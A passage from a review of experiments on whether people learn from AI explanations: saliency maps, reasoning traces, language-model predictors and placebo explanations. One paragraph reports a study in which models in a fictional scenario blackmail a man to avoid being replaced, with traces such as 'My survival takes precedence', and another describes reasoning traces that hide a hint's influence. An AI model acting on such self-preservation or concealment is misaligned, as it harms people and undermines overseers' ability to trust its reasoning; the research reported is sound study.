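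The weights did seem to help with editing. Participants who had seen them lowered the linear model's confidence by 8.9 points on average in the test, compared with 5.9 for those who had not. The difference was significant in one of the researchers' analyses and just short of significance in another.

The largest benefit was in editing text to change the answers of BERT, a neural language model from Google. Arora and colleagues trained a linear model to imitate BERT's answers and listed the 20 words that counted most towards each answer. In the training phase, some participants saw this list and highlights based on the linear model. In the test, their edits lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points and flipped 32% of its answers, compared with 9.2 points and 12% for people who had seen no explanations. But they were no better at predicting BERT's answers. LIME did not help with prediction or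 editing. Integrated gradients, another method that explains one output at a time, helped with editing only while the explanations were visible.

These results show that people who fail to predict the model may still have learned something about it. A participant who knows that "family" counts towards "fake" can delete it without knowing how the other words add up. But success at editing does not show that participants understand how BERT combines words, because they can edit by following a list of words.

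### Knowing where a network looks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, compared six attribution methods in three situations. They collected data from 1,150 people online and kept the data from the 723 who passed their checks. Each person studied photographs with a network's answers, then predicted its answers for new photographs without maps. They assigned each person to only one condition to rule out practice effects, which they consider a serious flaw in Hase and Bansal's design. Participants could look back at their most recent examples, so the task depended less on memory.

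The first situation was a version of the wolf and husky problem, in which the network relied on the background. In the last of three rounds, people who had seen no maps were right 63% of the time, compared with 84% for those who saw maps from Grad-CAM, which marks broad regions, and 78% for those who saw maps from either Occlusion or SmoothGrad. People who saw placebo maps, which marked where human eyes would tend to look, were right 61% of the time, so the useful maps did more than give people something extra to study.

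The second situation involved leaves from two plant families that untrained people cannot easily tell apart. Three methods led to significant but smaller improvements: SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and a basic method called Saliency. The network seemed to rely on fine details such as leaf veins and edges. Saliency, which scores each pixel separately, was among the worst methods for the wolves but tied for the highest overall score for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that broad maps suit large features such as snow, and fine maps suit small ones.

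In the third situation, a network often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and no method helped. Colin and colleagues argue that this is because an attribution shows where the important pixels are but not what about them matters, as with the woodpecker's head. Knowing the location is enough when the map highlights snow, because viewers recognize snow and can look for it in the next photograph, but not when the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox. The researchers also found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which supports their explanation. But they compared only three situations, which also differed in the networks used and in how well people did without the maps.

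The researchers also checked whether more faithful maps were more useful. They measured faithfulness in a common way, by removing the pixels a map ranks highest and recording how far the network's score falls. Maps that did well on this measure were no more helpful to people, and some of the least helpful methods did best on it. Faithfulness may still matter, because the measure may be poor. The methods also produce maps that look very different, so a faithful map may have failed because it was hard to read.

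### Varying how correct the explanation is

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by making explanations that looked alike and differed only in correctness. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data from 200 people. Each participant saw a series of jagged curves and predicted whether a fictional AI would put each one in class A or class B. The researchers had added a peak to every curve in class A and a valley to every curve in class B, each hidden among random bumps of about the same size. A heatmap marked where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley.

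For one group, the heatmap covered all of the correct stretch of the curve. For the other groups, the researchers shifted it sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the correct answer after each one, and then predicted 20 more without feedback.

| Overlap with the right region | Mean accuracy | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
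| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than with fully correct heatmaps, and close to the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the data were consistent with anything from a drop of almost 15 points to a slight gain. The study shows that large errors in an explanation reduce accuracy, but not how small an error must be to have no effect.

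Even with fully correct heatmaps, some people did very well and others were close to guessing, a split that the average does not show. Of the 51 participants in this group, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of those 23 described the peaks and valleys, while nine described something else and two reported no pattern. Across the whole group, 31 people named a wrong characteristic, such as the overall trend of the curve or the position of the highlighted area.

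This is direct evidence that people can draw a false rule from a correct explanation. It also shows that people can predict well without describing the rule correctly. Some of the nine may have learned to recognize the right shapes without being able to put them into words, and the question may have prompted others to make up a rule on the spot. In the groups with shifted heatmaps, it is harder to blame people for a wrong rule, because the heatmap partly highlighted the wrong place. Baer and colleagues had no group without heatmaps, so they cannot tell whether the badly shifted ones misled people or just didn't help.

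### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the tasks require different things. A person only has to notice the snow to exploit the wolf classifier, but has to combine dozens of small effects to predict a linear model of hotel reviews. Attributions are well suited to pointing out a single strong influence, and they have helped most in tasks that depend on one.

Prior knowledge can help people use an explanation. Viewers who see snow highlighted already know what snow looks like and that it is not part of a wolf. Baer's participants had no such knowledge of the curves, and many could not work out what the highlighted stretches had in common across curves. But prior knowledge can also leave an explanation with little to add, as it did for Shen and Huang's workers, who could often guess the model's wrong label by resemblance alone.

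An explanation can also reveal the network's answer. Colin and colleagues give the example of a map that only encodes that answer. Anyone who could see it during the test would predict perfectly without learning anything about how the network works. Hiding explanations during the test prevents this, but it also makes the result depend on participants' memory.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, measured how much this choice matters. Their 340 participants predicted the answers of networks that classified wines and mushrooms from six measurements. Some learned from a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer, and others from a list of weights, one for each measurement. Both were simplified imitations of the network that matched its answer in 90% of the cases shown. With the tree in view, people who had learned from it were right 79% of the time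 about mushrooms and 75% about wines. Without it, they were right 64% of the time about both, so much of their success came from following the branches to an answer. For people who had learned from weights, having them in view made no significant difference.

Which explanation worked better thus depended on the test. Trees did better than weights for mushrooms when people could see the explanations (79% to 66%), but weights did better than trees for wines when the explanations were hidden (72% to 64%). Reading an answer off a tree is fine if the tree will also be available in practice, but it isn't evidence that the person has learned how the network behaves. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded 300 other people who failed a short comprehension test, so these figures come from people who could already read the displays.

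### Bearing on present models

Most of the models in these experiments were small by today's standards. Hase and Bansal's income classifier, for example, had two hidden layers of 50 units each. Almost all of the models chose between a few fixed answers. A current chatbot may write several pages, and it is hard to say when someone has predicted those correctly. The sizes of the gains and losses may therefore not carry over to current chatbots.

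Findings that depend on the reader or on the form of the explanation are more likely to hold for more advanced models. A heatmap over a fox's ear does not show what about the ear matters, however advanced the network is. A larger model does not make people better at adding up hundreds of word scores, and it is likely to combine words in ways too complicated for a sum to represent.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* tested attributions for three more recent language models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, that answered questions about a passage of text. The attributions came from a method that, like LIME, alters parts of the input and measures the effect. The predictor was another language model, GPT-5-mini. When told which sentence had most influenced an answer, it predicted the model's exact answer to a different question about the same passage 10 to 17 percentage points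 more often. Telling it which word had mattered most changed its accuracy by at most about one point. This fits the idea that readers have to fill in too much when they are given only a highlighted word. The researchers leave open how closely such predictions match those of people, who may be less willing than a program to reread the passage for every question.

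## Experiments on reasoning traces and explanations in words

A highlighted word leaves the reader to work out why it mattered, whereas a written explanation can give the full reason. But people read a model's text as they would human writing, expecting each sentence to build on earlier ones and the stated reasons to be the real ones. Several recent experiments have tested how much these expectations mislead readers.

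### Finding the steps that matter

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning trace influenced later ones. They treated each sentence as a step, and counted one step as a cause of another if deleting the first changed the second. Let M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) be the sentence that model M writes next, given the question q and the steps so far. Then an earlier step s_c is a cause of step s_t if and only if

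M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) ≉ M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c)

where ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning.

The traces came from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, working on 15 grade-school maths problems. A third model rated how similar each new sentence was to the original. The researchers counted a step as a cause if the rating was 2 or lower out of 10, and as having no influence if it was 8 or higher. They wrote 50 questions, each showing a trace up to a target step and marking four earlier steps, one of which was a cause. As a hint, each question showed how the target would have begun without the causal step.

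Eighty people with university degrees answered all 50 questions and got 29% right on average, where guessing would give 25%. Nobody scored above 48%. The standard error across participants is only about one percentage point, so luck doesn't explain the above-chance average on these particular questions. But the improvement over guessing is very small, and people who spent longer on a question did no better.

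In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

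The correct answer is C, although B looks like the source of the 60 metres. The model doesn't need B because the original problem also gives the distance and is still in its context, so a careful reader could rule B out. It is much harder to see why C matters and D doesn't, because both only announce that the model is about to work through the problem. Without C, the model's next sentence would have begun "So first, maybe I should find", though the model might still have mentioned the 60 metres in the sentence after that.

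Levy and colleagues also checked whether people did better as a group. At least half of the participants chose the same option on 25 of the 50 questions, and that option was right on 10 of them (40%, the figure in the main text). The abstract's figure of 42% must be wrong, because it would mean ten and a half questions. Ten out of 25 is not clearly better than guessing, which would do at least that well about 7% of the time. On the other 15 of those 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same wrong step, so their errors were not just random guesses.

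Accuracy was 37.8% on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on traces from Qwen3-32B. A score below 25% suggests that readers' expectations led them away from the right step. But each model supplied only some of the 50 questions, so the gap may partly reflect which questions the researchers selected.

### Does deletion find the right steps?

These scores are only as meaningful as the deletion test, which may pick up accidents of wording that no reader could be expected to infer. Levy and colleagues made the models choose the most likely continuation at every point to keep random variation from affecting the results. But this also means that a small change in probability can replace one sentence with another. Suppose a model is 51% likely to continue with one sentence and 49% likely to continue with another. Deleting a stock phrase might reverse these figures, and the phrase would count as a cause.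 In another case, deleting a step might lower the probability of a sentence from 95% to 55%. The model would still choose that sentence, so the step would count as having no influence.

Requiring a large difference in meaning does not solve this problem, since two almost equally likely sentences can mean very different things. The published examples suggest that the problem matters in practice. The paper prints four questions on which the most popular answer was right, and in all four the correct step contains facts or a calculation. It also prints four on which the most popular answer was wrong, and in two of these the correct step is a stock phrase. In one of those two, the model writes "Wait, is that right?" after calculating the price of 16 glasses, and this sentence supposedly depends on the opening "Okay, let's see."

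Deletion can also miss steps that the model did use. If two steps give the model the same information, deleting either one may change nothing. In another question, the model writes that a 100% increase would double a value, and three steps later, after reconsidering, repeats that "100% increase is doubling". Most participants thought the second statement depended on the first. It did not according to the deletion test, but the model may have used the first statement even though it didn't need it.

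In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue that a single trace is not enough to establish causes, because a model could have written many different traces for the same question. They removed sentences from traces and had the model rewrite the rest, up to 100 times per sentence, and found that the removed idea often came back later. They therefore resampled until the idea stayed away before measuring the effect on the final decision. They also found that inserting sentences the model would not have written at that point had small and unstable effects. Levy's deletions may create similarly unnatural texts, although Macar and colleagues tested insertions rather than deletions of this kind.

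*Thought Anchors* (2025) uses a measure that avoids the all-or-nothing problem. The influence of sentence i on a later sentence j is

P(j appears, given i) − P(j appears, given a resampled replacement for i)

where "appears" means that the model writes a sentence with a similar meaning. A reversal from 51% to 49% would then count as an influence of 0.02, and a fall from 95% to 55% as 0.40. Readers might do better against this standard, but neither of these two papers tested human readers.

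The objection therefore explains some of the errors, but probably not all of them. In a question about sheep, the target sentence begins "So if Seattle is 20", and the correct step is "Seattle has 20 sheep." The most popular choice was instead the step saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, even though the wording of the target points to the right answer. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting which deletion will change a model's next sentence, but not that they misunderstand how the model solved the problem, since most of these changes may not have affected the solution.

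Macar and colleagues also found a case where a natural reading of the traces seems to be wrong. They used a fictional scenario in which models sometimes blackmail a man by threatening to expose his affair. The traces contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader could take as the motive. But these sentences were the easiest kind to get rid of in all four models tested, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan had more effect. The experiment shows only that stating the motive had little effect on the choice, since a model could still have a tendency towards self-preservation that it does not need to write down.

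Some influences on a model's answer may not be visible in any single sentence of its reasoning trace. Researchers gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and collected 40 traces that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more of the trace they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. Each step was plausible enough that the model did not immediately reverse course, so a human reader might not have noticed anything wrong.

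### Predicting the model's next answer

People who misread individual steps may still learn enough to predict the model. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions before and after seeing its explanation of its answer to the original question. The explanations raised their confidence by more than a quarter of the scale's range, but accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

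If all of the predictions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this gain would run from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. If the same people predicted the same answers twice, the gain would be statistically significant only if no more than about 50 of the 700 predictions had changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The paper doesn't report how many changed.

The abstract says that explanations "consistently improve" accuracy for both people and language models. This overstates the results for people. The researchers altered the questions in seven ways, and people made 100 predictions for each alteration before and after the explanation. Accuracy rose for five alterations, stayed the same for one and fell for one, and no change was larger than 6 points. According to the paper's limitations section, the study was too small to detect small effects reliably.

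Participants also wrote how they made their predictions, which gives some idea of when explanations help. One explanation mentioned programmes that provide free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils. A participant applied this to a new question and concluded that few pupils are guaranteed lunch at school. Another explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant wrote that "police officers will be judged dangerous" and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one. This is a clear example of over-interpretation, because the comparison did not settle what GPT-4 would say about the police. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate patterns and did not count how often each occurred.

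### Judging whether an answer is right

Most people who read a reasoning trace want to know whether to believe the answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied this judgement using science and maths problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

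The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answers. The other four groups also saw, respectively, the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, and arguments for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards, so they were not a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers.

Palod and colleagues describe traces and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative". Sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) can separate these two effects. The paper reports recall, which is the hit rate H, and precision P, the share of accepted answers that were right. Because half of the answers were right, the false-alarm rate F follows from these:

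F = H(1 − P)/P

With the reasoning trace, H is 0.760 and P is 0.579, so F is about 0.55 and d′ is 0.71 − 0.13 = 0.58. The published percentages match 96 judgements of right answers and 96 of wrong ones in every condition except the answer alone, where they match 92 of each. The table uses these counts.

| Shown with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
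| Answer alone | 60.9% | 53.3% | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 0.58 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52.1% | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

People who saw traces accepted answers more readily, but they were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, by about as much as people who saw arguments for and against. Compared with the answer alone, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2. Even one-sided arguments were associated with better discrimination (a higher d′). On these figures, "persuasive and somewhat informative" would be a better description. The advantage of showing both sides is that it improved people's judgements without making them more likely to accept answers.

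The paper also reports false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was highest with the answer alone (47.3%) and lower with the trace (41.9%) and the one-sided argument (43.9%). These figures contradict the paper's statement that traces and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust.

All of these differences are uncertain. The trace's advantage over the answer alone was 0.38 in d′, with a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.90. The difference in c was −0.24, with an interval from −0.50 to 0.02. These intervals treat the judgements as independent and are probably too narrow, because each person made eight judgements and everyone saw four of the same problems. So the study does not firmly establish that traces inform people or make them readier to accept answers. To detect a difference of 0.38 reliably, the researchers would have needed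 nearly four times as many people in each condition.

Other figures in the paper suggest that finding a trace helpful can be misleading. After each judgement, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They had accepted 87% of the answers when they said yes, but only 36% when they said no. The published figures imply that accuracy differed far less, with about 55% of the answers right when participants said yes and 44% when they said no. It is unclear which caused which, since participants rated helpfulness after judging the answer and may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

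### Preferred formats and useful formats

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared how people preferred a model's reasoning to be presented with how well they found errors. They had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and planted a single known error in some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, tried to locate the errors.

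| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

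The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, was among the worst for finding errors, while plain step-by-step reasoning was the best on both measures. This shows that a format can be popular without helping people find mistakes. But the plan format was only slightly more popular than plain reasoning (13 people against 11), which is too small a difference to show that people prefer it.

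People were partly right about which format was best for checking. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to detect, the most common choice was plain reasoning, with 16 votes. The series of smaller problems got the most votes for making errors easiest to locate, with 13, and it was in fact second best. The researchers emphasize that this format also produced the most false alarms. But with 50 people and only some solutions left correct, the false-alarm rates of 20.8% and 7.7% probably represent about 5 in 24 and 2 in 26, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between locating 95.5% and 57.1% of errors is much harder to attribute to chance.

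Participants also picked the step they thought led most directly to the answer. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 depending on the format, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Formats with explicit plans or templates made it easier to notice a change of approach but did not help people agree on which step mattered most.

### Language models in place of human subjects

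Researchers increasingly test explanations with language models instead of people, because models can make thousands of predictions cheaply. The largest such test is much more favourable to written explanations than the human studies are. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign. Five models, including four of the 18, then predicted the original model's answers for similar cases that differed in one or two details, with and without its explanation.

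The researchers measured the gain as a share of the largest improvement possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, about 35% of the possible 27.5-point gain. Across the 18 models, this share ranged from 11% to 37%. In the one model family where the researchers compared them, the explanations given to users were more useful than the reasoning traces. The traces were about five times as long, which may have made the relevant information harder to find.

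These gains are good evidence that the explanations contained usable information, but some of it may not have come from the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, most of the benefit remained. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by between 1.7 and 3 points for the other four families. The small but consistent advantage of a model's own explanations is the study's best evidence that models have some special access to their own reasons. The rest of the gain could come from any sensible account of why someone might give that answer.

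Explanations also reduced a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they wrongly predicted that the answer would change in 17% to 39% of the cases where it stayed the same. With one, the rate was 12% to 20%. Part of the gain may therefore come from predicting "no change" more often, rather than from a better understanding of when the answer would change. People may not start with the same bias, in which case explanations would help them less.

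The explanations sometimes misled every predictor. Given the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in about 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. A human reader who believed the stated principle would presumably have made the same mistake as the predictors.

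Language models can also do well at these tests while making little use of the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had four fairly small language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. They balanced the cases so that the classifiers were right half of the time, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet on several datasets the predictors scored above 70% when given only a description of the task and the names of the categories. To do so, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifiers' mistakes, presumably because the same texts are hard for both.

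Adding explanations changed the predictors' answers only slightly. One method described a classifier's concept of "dentist" with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while another used words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, both methods led to the same average score. Poché and colleagues suggest that the predictors mostly solved the task themselves, but note that this doesn't prove the predictors ignored the explanations.

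One remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a predictor can't succeed just by solving the task itself. But an explanation can then score well by revealing what the labels mean. The researchers showed this with a dummy explanation that only named the category, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It beat every real method, even though it contained no information about how the classifier worked.

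This criticism does not overturn Mayne and colleagues' result, because they subtracted the accuracy predictors achieved without explanations. A predictor that ignored the explanation would show no gain, so bypassing is more likely to make a useful explanation look useless. Still, when the predictor is a language model, neither a high score nor a small gain is enough to establish how useful an explanation is.

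The available comparison suggests that these results may not carry over to people. Hong and Roth gave their prediction task to two language models as well as to people. Explanations raised accuracy by an average of about 30 points for the weaker model and 15 for the stronger one, but by only 2 points for people. The language models' averages cover explanations from three models, while people saw only GPT-4's. The language models could also decline to make a prediction, so part of their gain may come from declining less often. But even on the questions that people had answered, the language model's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

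Tests with language models can therefore show that an explanation contains useful information, but not that people will find that information or avoid concluding more than the explanation supports. Such tests are suitable for comparing many explanations before a human study and discarding those that are plainly misleading. Over-interpretation depends on the reader, so measuring it requires human subjects, at least until a language model has been shown to make the same errors as people on the same items.

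## Placebo explanations and the feeling of understanding

In Hong and Roth's experiment, written explanations raised people's confidence but barely changed their accuracy. Everyone read real explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the content made people confident or any fluent text would have. Researchers can separate these possibilities with a placebo.

### What a placebo control separates

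Medical researchers compare a new drug with an inert pill because patients who expect to improve often report that they have. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues found a similar effect with software in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022). They told some people that an AI would watch them through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them, though the program did neither. In two experiments, with 369 and 100 people, being told this raised people's expectations of their own performance but had no significant effect on their error rates.

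A placebo study of explanations ideally has three groups. Let R, P and N be the average ratings from people who see a real explanation, a placebo and no explanation. Then

R − N = (P − N) + (R − P)

The first bracket is the effect of seeing something that looks like an explanation, and the second is the effect of its content. A study without a placebo group measures only the sum of these two effects.

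The split depends on the quality of the placebo, which should match the real explanation in length and layout and look plausible. A heatmap that highlights empty sky in a photograph of a dog is a poor placebo because it may lead viewers to conclude that the model is bad.

### The photocopier experiment

The idea of an empty explanation goes back to *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The table shows how many people agreed.

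| | Request only | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Popular accounts tend to report only the first row, which is based on 15 or 16 people per group. Of 15 people in each group, 14 agreed when given an empty reason and 9 agreed when given none, a difference of five people. Gelman (2024), in *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, combined the small and large favours and found that 37.5% agreed with no reason, 50% with an empty reason and 62.5% with a real one. This gives the empty reason an advantage of 12.5 percentage points over no reason, with a standard error of about 11. Gelman also calculated that the data are too noisy to establish Langer's actual claim, that empty reasons work for small favours but not for large ones.

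Folkes's 1985 partial replication, which Gelman describes, did not find the same pattern. In one of its studies, people were less willing to let someone go first if that person didn't want to wait than if they felt sick, so they were evidently paying attention to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

People can also let a stranger use a photocopier out of courtesy, without believing or understanding anything. The experiment gave later researchers a useful design, but it is weak evidence about how people respond to explanations of AI.

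### Trust in a diet app

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the design for an app that recommends meals. Thirty people, ten in each group, used the app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight. The placebo explanation was that the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real explanation was that the algorithm would use them to calculate figures such as her minimum calorie intake.

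Only 2 of the 10 people who saw no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with 9 of the 10 who saw the placebo and all 10 who saw the real explanation. On six of the eight questions about trust and understanding, the placebo and real groups had the same median rating, 4 out of 5. But on the question about trusting the algorithm, the median was 3 without an explanation, 4 with the placebo and 5 with the real one, so the explanation's content seems to have raised trust as much as the presence of a text did. Eiband and colleagues reported no significance tests for these small groups and concluded only that placebos "may" produce similar trust.

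The app recommended salad for lunch. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. The placebo explanation included the claim that people would "reach the best result with the recommendation", and the four who chose salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother. Although this looks like a placebo effect on behaviour as well as on ratings, they may have believed a factual claim that the group without explanations never saw.

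The "real" explanation did not describe an algorithm either, because the app had none. The researchers had written its recommendations in advance. The two explanations differed in how much detail they gave, and participants could not check either one. The study therefore suggests that people trust an app more when it gives reasons, but it does not test whether they can tell a true reason from a false one.

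### Ratings that missed a useful explanation

Two later studies also measured what people learned. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, recruited online workers to solve chess puzzles based on two tactics, forks and pins. During practice, an AI assistant recommended a move after each mistake. One group saw only the recommendation. Another also saw a placebo such as "This move is the most advantageous", which the recommendation already implied. The third saw what the researchers call an actionable explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All the groups then solved new puzzles without help.

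Participants scored higher on a puzzle if they solved it quickly and in few moves. In the test, the average score was 0.129 after actionable explanations, 0.102 after placebos and 0.110 after none. Actionable explanations did significantly better than placebos (p = 0.024), but not significantly better than no explanations. These figures exclude 44% of the test attempts, which were unfinished, very slow or full of errors. The share excluded was almost the same in each group, so the exclusions probably don't explain the difference.

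Despite this, the three groups' ratings did not differ significantly for satisfaction with the practice, satisfaction with the assistant or how much they thought its messages explained. The paper's data do not support the claim in its abstract that most explanations will increase satisfaction whatever their quality, since neither kind of explanation led to significantly higher ratings than no explanation. A survey alone would have missed the benefit of the better explanations.

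With only about 30 people per group, the survey could also have missed a moderate difference in ratings. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) addressed this with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference larger than a chosen size, in this case half a point on a seven-point scale. Its 189 participants, 63 in each group, chose the ages at which imaginary people should start claiming US Social Security pensions. For someone with a long life expectancy, the placebo explanation was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable explanation was that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments.

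In the test, people's choices were off by an average of 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebos and 2.87 after none. The difference between actionable explanations and placebos was again significant (p = 0.0025). Satisfaction with the assistant was equivalent in those two groups, though only just (p = 0.048). The actionable group rated the explanations as somewhat more helpful, but the data established neither a difference nor equivalence. People may therefore have partly noticed which explanations were useful.

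People who made smaller errors gave higher ratings for the practice (r = −0.39) and for the explanations' helpfulness (r = −0.32). They could have based these ratings on their results rather than on a sense of how much they had learned, because the program showed them their error after every answer and they filled in the survey at the end.

In both studies, the researchers wrote the explanations, which taught chess or pension rules rather than how a neural network works. The results show that people's satisfaction with an explanation does not always reflect how much they learn from it. They don't show how often this happens with heatmaps or reasoning traces, though Hase and Bansal also found that students' ratings of explanations did not predict which ones helped.

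### Random bars and a shortcut

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) used a placebo to test decisions rather than ratings. The researchers asked 796 people to compare models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings. Each person saw ten pairs of bar charts showing which features of a listing had influenced each of two models' predictions, and chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. The New York model was always the right choice because the researchers had tested both on New York listings.

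For some participants, the bars showed the weights of a simple linear model, fitted by one of two standard methods called ridge and lasso. For others, they came from SHAP, an attribution method that starts from the model's average output and divides the difference between that and the actual output among the features:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

where f(x) is the model's output, φ₀ is the average output and each other φ is one feature's score. The placebo group saw bars of random lengths. The researchers also used two versions of the data, a dense one with 19 numerical features and a sparse one with eight extra features, mostly categories.

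| Percentage correct | Dense data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Random bars | 49.5 | 60.2 |
| Ridge | 55.1 | 46.7 |
| Lasso | 54.1 | 54.3 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 |

On the sparse data, people who saw SHAP charts were right almost 70% of the time, and people who saw random bars were right 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the content of the SHAP charts accounts for only about 9 of the roughly 20 points above chance. People who saw the ridge model's true weights did worse than people who saw random ones.

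Dinu and colleagues suggest that people shown random bars might have succeeded by comparing the models' errors, because each display also showed the model's error on that listing. Always choosing the model with the smaller error would be right for five of the ten dense examples and six of the ten sparse ones, and the placebo group scored almost exactly 50% and 60%. The instructions told people not to use this shortcut, but the researchers note that only another experiment could confirm that people complied. Whatever the reason for the placebo group's scores, they show that part of the apparent benefit did not come from the explanations. The study did not measure people's trust in the models, so it cannot show whether random bars are as persuasive as real ones.

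### Placebos that do not reassure

Poor explanations can also make people trust a system less. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people in an image-classification experiment underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human viewer. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI's predictions. People shown bogus explanations, which were plausible but did not faithfully reflect the AI, were less likely to follow it than people shown no explanation.

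One likely reason for the disagreement is that the placebos differed. "This move is the most advantageous" is uninformative but gives people nothing to object to, whereas a strange heatmap can make them doubt the system, and they can disagree with an argument about a song. Shymanski and colleagues make a similar distinction, noting that their placebos did not contradict what users expected. The apparent source of an explanation may also matter. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, they describe an experiment by Bingjie Liu in which placebo explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when they thought a machine had.

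The results are therefore consistent with the claim that people rarely penalize an explanation for being empty if nothing in it looks wrong. They don't support the broader claim that any explanation increases trust.

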